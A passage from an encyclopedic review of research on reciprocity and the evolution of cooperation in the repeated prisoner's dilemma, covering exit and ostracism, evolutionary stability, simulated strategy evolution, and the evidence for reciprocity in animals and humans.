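John Orbell, Peregrine Schwartz-Shea and Randy Simmons tested this prediction with groups of nine people in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (1984). Cooperators did not leave more often than defectors, and there was some evidence that defectors left more readily. Cooperators were more optimistic about how many others would cooperate, but the experimenters rejected this as the reason they stayed. Their data suggested that many cooperators stayed against their own interest, out of the same concern for the group that had led them to cooperate.

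Orbell and Robyn Dawes later gave optimism a larger role in their account of a two-player game that people could decline to play. They argued in 1991 that people tend to expect others to act as they would themselves, so cooperators are more willing to play and collect more of the gains from mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in their 1993 experiment, people inclined to cooperate did better when they could opt out than when they had to play, while those inclined to defect generally did worse.

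Both experiments support the idea that cooperation can survive an exit option. They give weaker support to Axelrod's theory, which was meant to work for players who care only about their own scores, because concern for the group and a habit of projecting one's own intentions onto others are different explanations from reciprocity.

### Expelling a defector

Ostracism lets the group punish only the defector. In the ten-player game, the nine contributors earn 3.5 points each whether they tolerate the defector or expel them, but an expelled defector no longer earns 4.5. But the nine would earn 4 each if they forgave the defector and the defector began contributing, so a defector might doubt that the group would carry out a threat of expulsion.

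In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) showed how the threat of ostracism can be credible even when everyone knows which round is the last. In their model, each round starts with a vote in which a single blackball excludes a player for that round. The remaining players then choose whether to cooperate. A player using the strategy they studied, Banishment, cooperates until the last round and blackballs anyone who has defected, failed to blackball a defector, or blackballed someone without cause.

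Everyone defects in the last round, so a larger group no longer benefits its members, and they lose nothing by expelling someone. They can therefore credibly threaten to expel anyone who defects in the next-to-last round. This threat keeps players cooperating in that round, and the same reasoning extends back to the start. Backward induction, which usually rules out cooperation in a game with a known end, helps sustain cooperation here.

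The result depends on strong assumptions. Exclusion must hurt a player more than cooperating does, players must not be too impatient, and members must lose nothing by voting to expel. In the last round, members have nothing to gain by expelling anyone, so the result would fail if they lost even a little by voting. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's remedy was "a little morality", a slight satisfaction in punishing wrongdoers. Their model also does not fit groups that cannot exclude anyone, such as most firms facing a competitor who cuts prices.

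Ostracism can enforce harmful customs just as well. In one of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six players follow a custom that benefits none of them, because each fears being expelled for breaking it. Each earns 125 points over two rounds, when they could have earned 200.

Carol Barner-Barry's 1986 study describes a real case of ostracism, in which a class of young children shut out a bully without adults telling them to. It is good evidence that ostracism does not need formal rules or sophisticated calculation. As a single case, it cannot show how often ostracism works, or whether the children were protecting cooperation or just avoiding someone they feared.

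### Finding new partners

If people leave partners who defect, defectors will have shorter games than cooperators. Marcus Feldman and Ewart Thomas studied this possibility in 1987 by making the chance of another round depend on the player's own last choice. The chance is w after cooperating and u after defecting.

Consider a lone TIT FOR TAT player among constant defectors. It gets S in the first round and reaches a second with probability w. From then on it defects as well, which is worth P/(1 − u) in total, the same as a constant defector gets from the start. The newcomer does better if

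S + wP/(1 − u) > P/(1 − u), or S(1 − u) > P(1 − w).

If defectors' games end sooner, even rare reciprocators may spread without arriving in clusters. This cannot happen when u = w, because the condition then becomes S > P, which is never true in a prisoner's dilemma. With S = 0.5, P = 1 and w = 0.9, the condition holds when u is less than 0.8.

This condition always fails with the tournament payoffs, because S is 0, which makes the left side 0, while the right side is positive for any w below 1. Cooperating with a defector then earns no more than not playing, and a better chance of continuing cannot make up for that. Feldman and Thomas found an exception to the rule that a lone reciprocator cannot spread among defectors, but it does not apply to the game Axelrod used.

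Defectors can also leave, which is a more serious problem. In a population of TIT FOR TAT players who know nothing about strangers, someone can defect, leave before the partner retaliates, and do the same to the next partner. As long as new partners are easy to find, this earns 5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Raising w does not help, because the defector never stays for a second round. Axelrod and Dion's claim that exit leaves the original conclusions undisturbed is therefore too strong. It holds only if something stops defectors from moving on, such as a reputation that follows them or a shortage of new partners.

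Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara showed in 2009 that a slow start can also work. If new partners must defect for a while before they cooperate, a player who leaves has to go through this again. With the tournament payoffs and two such rounds, a player who keeps exploiting partners and leaving averages (1 + 1 + 5)/3, or about 2.3 points a round, less than the 3 points of a lasting partnership. But partners who start this way are not *nice* in Axelrod's sense, because they defect first.

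Leaving can still help cooperators when they use it to get away from defectors. In *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011), Athena Aktipis simulated individuals that followed a simple rule of staying in groups that gave them high returns and leaving the rest. Cooperators had the advantage when individuals had little tolerance for defectors. Individuals did not have to recognize or remember anyone, so this sort of assortative meeting requires very little intelligence.

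People may be worse at choosing partners in advance. In the experiment in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, players rejected intending cooperators more often than intending defectors. The researchers had expected them to do no better or worse than chance.

People can also leave too readily. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) paired people in joint projects with uncertain results, where each partner could only partly observe what the other did. When leaving was easy, too many people left, partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave and did not want to be left alone. Pairs did better overall when leaving was hard. Axelrod's original model did not allow players to leave, so some of this stability was built into its assumptions.

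## Whether reciprocity lasts in a population, and how often it is observed

Whether reciprocity lasts also depends on which new strategies enter the population. In 1984 Axelrod tested TIT FOR TAT against one new strategy at a time, and it can resist any of them if w is high enough. By 1988 other researchers had shown that two new strategies together could displace it even when neither could alone.

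### Ties and drift

Let V(i, j) be the total that strategy i earns against strategy j. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, strategy i is collectively stable if, for every other strategy j,

V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i).

Maynard Smith's *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, has to meet a stricter condition. For every j, either

V(i, i) > V(j, i), or V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) > V(j, j).

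The two definitions treat ties differently. A newcomer that scores exactly as well as the residents does not violate collective stability, but selection does not remove it, so its numbers can rise by chance. An ESS must score higher against such a newcomer than the newcomer scores against itself, so selection drives the newcomer out as it becomes more common.

TIT FOR TAT is not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). At w = 0.9, TIT FOR TAT players and unconditional cooperators each earn 30 points, whichever of the two they meet. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread by drift, which does no harm until a constant defector (ALL D) appears. ALL D earns 14 points against TIT FOR TAT but 50 against an unconditional cooperator, so on average it earns more than the residents' 30 once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44 percent of the population.

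In their 1981 article, Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton based their model on the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) and concluded that reciprocity could resist invasion once fully established. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that the proof supported only a weaker condition than an ESS requires.

### The ratchet

Axelrod's case that cooperation would last relied on clusters. Imagine a few TIT FOR TAT players arriving among constant defectors, too few to affect the defectors' scores. The newcomers play a share p of their games with one another. At w = 0.9, they earn 30 points from each other and 9 from a defector, while the defectors earn 10 from each other. The newcomers do better if

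30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21.

They need to play less than 5 percent of their games with one another.

A cluster of defectors cannot take over a population of TIT FOR TAT players in the same way. Defectors earn 10 from each other and 14 from the residents, while the residents earn 30 from each other. No pair of players can average more than R points each per round, which the residents already earn, so newcomers cannot outscore them by playing each other. If a nice strategy can resist a lone newcomer, it can also resist a cluster of identical ones. Axelrod concluded that social evolution has a "ratchet", meaning that clusters of reciprocators can invade a population of defectors, but not the reverse.

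### Two newcomers at once

The ratchet argument assumes that all newcomers are alike. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) drops that assumption. In its example, mutation keeps introducing a few players of SUSPICIOUS TIT FOR TAT, which defects on the first move and then copies the other player. The table gives the totals at w = 0.9.

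| Strategy | Against TIT FOR TAT | Against TIT FOR TWO TATS | Against SUSPICIOUS TIT FOR TAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIT FOR TAT | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| TIT FOR TWO TATS | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Alternate defection and cooperation | 26.3 | 40.5 | 22.3 |

TIT FOR TAT retaliates against the opening defection, and the two players then take turns defecting, which gives it a total of 5w/(1 − w²), or 23.7. TIT FOR TWO TATS ignores the opening defection, so both players cooperate from the second round on, and its total is 3w/(1 − w), or 27. The two nice strategies tie in every other game here, so this higher score lets TIT FOR TWO TATS spread without the luck that unconditional cooperators need.

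TIT FOR TWO TATS still has the weakness that TESTER exploited in Axelrod's second tournament. A player who alternates defection and cooperation earns 40.5 points against it, while residents earn 30 from each other. Once TIT FOR TWO TATS makes up about 26 percent of a population that otherwise plays TIT FOR TAT, a lone alternator does better than the residents.

The same argument works against any pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random. Another strategy can always behave identically among the residents but react differently to some move they never make. A third strategy can then make that move and reward the different reaction. According to Brembs's *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (1996), the proof holds whenever w is greater than the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 with the tournament payoffs.

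Axelrod and Dion accepted that this ended the ratchet, but they also saw a benefit, because if no strategy is safe, constant defection isn't either, and cooperation can start without clusters. SUSPICIOUS TIT FOR TAT ties with ALL D, since both defect throughout. If mutation adds a few players who cooperate twice and then copy their partner, SUSPICIOUS TIT FOR TAT earns 32 points from them at w = 0.9 and ALL D only 17.6, so SUSPICIOUS TIT FOR TAT spreads. Once it exceeds about 10 percent of the population, the players who open with cooperation also earn more than the defectors' 10 points.

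The review's phrase "no strategy" was too broad, because the proof did not cover strategies with a random element, such as generous TIT FOR TAT. The error turned out to be small, since, as Brembs notes, Lorberbaum extended the proof to these mixed strategies in 1994.

### How mistakes restore stability

A month after the review appeared, Boyd (1989) showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that the result depends on players never making mistakes. TIT FOR TAT and TIT FOR TWO TATS tie because neither defects against the other. If players sometimes defect by accident, every situation eventually arises, and strategies that react differently earn different amounts. A pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

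Plain TIT FOR TAT fails this test because retaliating after a partner's accidental defection earns less than forgiving it. At w = 0.9, a player can expect 26.3 points from the alternating defections that follow retaliation, compared with 30 from forgiving. The contrite version passes, and ALL D does too. Mistakes therefore stop twins from drifting in, but they don't favor cooperation over defection.

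Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, list both contrite TIT FOR TAT and Pavlov as evolutionarily stable in games with mistakes. But Pavlov is not evolutionarily stable under the tournament payoffs. At w = 0.9, ALL D earns about 31.1 points against Pavlov, slightly more than the 30 Pavlov earns against itself.

### What advantage reciprocators keep

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak looked for a weaker kind of stability that some strategies could have even when players make no mistakes. Under this definition, newcomers could tie with the residents, but no small group of newcomers, however mixed, could drive the residents out. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), they then compared how large a share of the population each strategy needs to avoid being driven out.

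No strategy is safe from every possible invasion if it makes up less than half of the population. As w approaches 1, strategies that are nice and retaliate at once need barely more than half. Less cooperative strategies need more, and constant defection (ALL D) needs the most. If players meet at random and w = 0.9, TIT FOR TAT outscores ALL D once it makes up just 1/17 of the population, so ALL D must make up more than 94 percent to be safe.

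This is probably the best surviving defense of Axelrod's claim that reciprocators have an advantage, although Bendor and Swistak conceded that part of his evolutionary account was false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that residents may survive each small invasion yet shrink slightly as a share of the population each time, until they lose the majority they need. TIT FOR TAT also loses its protection if it makes mistakes, because even a tiny group that makes fewer mistakes can displace it.

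García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what happens over many such invasions. They call a takeover *indirect* when a strategy that does just as well as the existing one spreads by chance and allows a third strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. If players make no mistakes and w is high enough, every equilibrium can be displaced this way. Some of these takeovers lead toward cooperation and others toward defection.

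García and van Veelen's simulations started with constant defectors and allowed strategies of any complexity to evolve. With T = 4 and w = 0.75, populations of 512 and 1,024 players kept moving between cooperation and defection. More elaborate strategies did not end the cycle, and García and van Veelen argued that the kinds of mutation matter more than how clever the players are.

The choice of strategies in a model can hide this instability. If the only strategies are unconditional cooperation, TIT FOR TAT and ALL D, then ALL D is an ESS, because both of the others score less against it than it scores against itself. If SUSPICIOUS TIT FOR TAT is added, ALL D is no longer an ESS. One of the principles in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) is that modelers should choose an unbiased set of strategies.

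Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that cooperation can last much longer in large, varied populations. Players remembered the last one or two rounds, always had a small chance of making an unusual move, and tended to copy others who scored more. Sometimes they switched to a random new strategy instead. With 1,000 players and a 1 percent chance of such a mutation, the populations reached the highest possible payoff in the prisoner's dilemmas he tried.

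They could do so even when the helper lost 95 percent as much as the other player gained. Under strong selection, populations of 1,000 spent almost all their time cooperating when the mutation rate was between 0.5 and 5 percent. Cooperation usually broke down because reciprocators drifted toward leniency, as in the older examples. In a large population, frequent mutation maintained a mixture of strategies that slowed this drift. It also supplied the reciprocators needed to end a spell of defection. In populations of 100, more mutation made cooperation collapse sooner.

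This restores something like Axelrod's ratchet, but a changing mixture of strategies maintains it, rather than TIT FOR TAT. Nowak's result also applies to games that never end (w = 1), where retaliation deters defection most strongly.

### Letting the computer find strategies

Axelrod had begun evolving strategies before the review. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod 1987) used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly selects, recombines and mutates candidate solutions. Each strategy had 64 bits for its replies to the 64 ways three rounds can go and six more for how it started, which allowed 2⁷⁰ different strategies. Axelrod began with 20 random ones and scored them against eight programs chosen to represent the second tournament.

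Most runs of the simulation produced strategies that resembled TIT FOR TAT and did about as well. In 11 of the 40 runs, the strategies did substantially better than TIT FOR TAT. The best ones defected on the first move, and sometimes the second, and used the other player's response to tell whether they could exploit it. If they couldn't, they returned to cooperation. Reciprocity therefore emerged without any hint from the tournament entrants, but being nice (never defecting first) was not always best.

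However, the evolved strategies had an unusually easy task because their eight opponents never changed. Axelrod also ran a version in which the strategies played one another. Cooperation fell at first, then recovered as reciprocators spread. García and van Veelen note that cycles of cooperation and defection were already visible in this work, although the populations were small and the runs lasted only 50 to 150 generations.

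Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, compared 164 strategies in simulations where one player at a time reproduced and replaced another. Some of the strategies they had evolved for this setting developed a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which they recognized their own kind. These were the best at resisting invasion. Unlike TIT FOR TAT, which treats every stranger alike, they favored their own kind.

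### Reciprocity among animals

Axelrod and Dion reported "substantial empirical support" for the theory. Recording two animals helping each other is not enough to show reciprocity, because other kinds of cooperation can look very similar. In *by-product mutualism*, animals help others just by pursuing their own interests, as when they join a flock for safety. In *pseudo-reciprocity*, an animal helps another because the other's self-interested behavior will then benefit the helper. Leimar and McNamara use "reciprocity" only where each partner could gain immediately by cheating and partners limit cheating by withholding help.

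One of the best-known cases in 1988 was Manfred Milinski's 1987 experiment with sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes approach a predator in pairs to inspect it. Milinski gave a single fish a mirror in place of a companion. In one mirror the reflection seemed to keep up with the fish, and in another, set at an angle, it seemed to fall behind. The fish went closer to the predator when the reflection seemed to keep up. That fits TIT FOR TAT, but a fish that simply likes to stay close to others might do the same. Leimar and McNamara add that it is unclear whether predator inspection is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

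Michael Lombardo's 1985 study of tree swallows had a similar weakness. Breeding pairs usually tolerate nonbreeding birds near their nests. Lombardo used stuffed birds and dead chicks to make it look as if nonbreeders had attacked a nest, and reported that the parents retaliated but later became tolerant again. Parents defending their young might do the same without keeping track of who had cooperated. The stuffed birds also could not respond to being punished or forgiven.

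The evidence for reciprocity in vampire bats has held up better. Bats that miss a few meals can starve, and Gerald Wilkinson reported in 1984 that well-fed bats regurgitated blood for hungry companions. Most of the sharing he saw in the wild was from mothers to their young, so kinship could explain much of it. Donors might also have been giving in to begging. In 2013, Gerald Carter and Wilkinson tested these explanations in a captive colony. The amount of food a bat had received from another was about 8.5 times better than kinship at predicting how much it gave that bat, and donors started the sharing more often than recipients did.

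In 2020, Carter and colleagues put unfamiliar bats together and watched relationships form. The bats groomed each other first, and some later began to share food. They seem to have been testing partners before risking more, an option that is missing when the only choices are full cooperation and defection. Leimar and McNamara accept that some form of reciprocity may contribute to food sharing, but they do not think the bats' network of relationships resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

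Axelrod and Dion also cited a counter-case, Nol's work on oystercatchers, and later experiments found more. Leimar and McNamara report that blue jays did not learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but did when cooperating brought a larger reward whatever the partner did. In several experiments, rats mostly ended up defecting. In another, both rats cooperated in almost half the rounds, but their sequence of moves fitted neither TIT FOR TAT nor Pavlov. Other rats did become somewhat more helpful after receiving help, though nobody knows how much this matters in the wild.

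Field experiments with pied flycatchers, small birds that gather in mobs to drive predators away, supported reciprocity between neighbors. But birds that join a mob late face less risk than those that start it, and they also benefit if the predator leaves. Other species often join in, and the birds would have to be surprisingly sophisticated to keep track of help given and received across species.

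A 2025 study in *Nature* by Alexis Earl and colleagues suggests that short studies may miss some reciprocity. The team analyzed 20 years of records on superb starlings, African birds that help others raise chicks. Birds preferred to help relatives, but they also helped particular nonrelatives, and some pairs swapped the roles of breeder and helper over the years. TIT FOR TAT requires a starling to stop helping a partner that fails to return the help, and these records cannot show whether starlings would do so.

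The evidence for reciprocity in a few animal species is better than it was in 1988, but the review was too strong in describing the evidence in general as "substantial". Leimar and McNamara cite a survey of animal societies which found that firm evidence of reciprocity is rare.

### Reciprocity among states and people

Axelrod and Dion cited Paul Huth's study of international politics, which examined 58 attempts to deter an attack on an ally or other third country. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender matched the opponent's military moves and bargained firmly but flexibly. Reciprocity predicts this pattern, but governments choose their policies with some idea of whom they face. A government may match the moves of an opponent that was already inclined to back down, and escalate against one that was not. Attempts at deterrence are also hard to identify. In 1990, Richard Ned Lebow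 and Janice Gross Stein disputed most of the cases in a related set that Huth had compiled with Bruce Russett.

Laboratory experiments can control the shadow of the future. In 1983, J. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth gave students prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and different chances of another round. A student who cooperates in such a game may fear retaliation, but may also just want to be fair.

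Pedro Dal Bó, who in 2005 still called the evidence on the shadow of the future scarce and inconclusive, ran an experiment that helps separate these motives. People cooperated about 9 percent of the time when there was no chance of another round, and about 38 percent when the chance was 3/4. They also cooperated more in games with an uncertain end than in games of the same average length with a known end, and fairness alone would not produce either difference.

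However, Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found in a 2018 survey of such experiments that people often defect even when w is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. People cooperate more reliably when reciprocating is the better choice even if the partner may well be a defector. With the tournament payoffs, if the partner is equally likely to use ALL D or TIT FOR TAT, TIT FOR TAT scores higher on average than ALL D only when w is more than 3/5. When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people in 2019 to write down their strategies, most chose ALL D, TIT FOR TAT or permanent retaliation after one defection.
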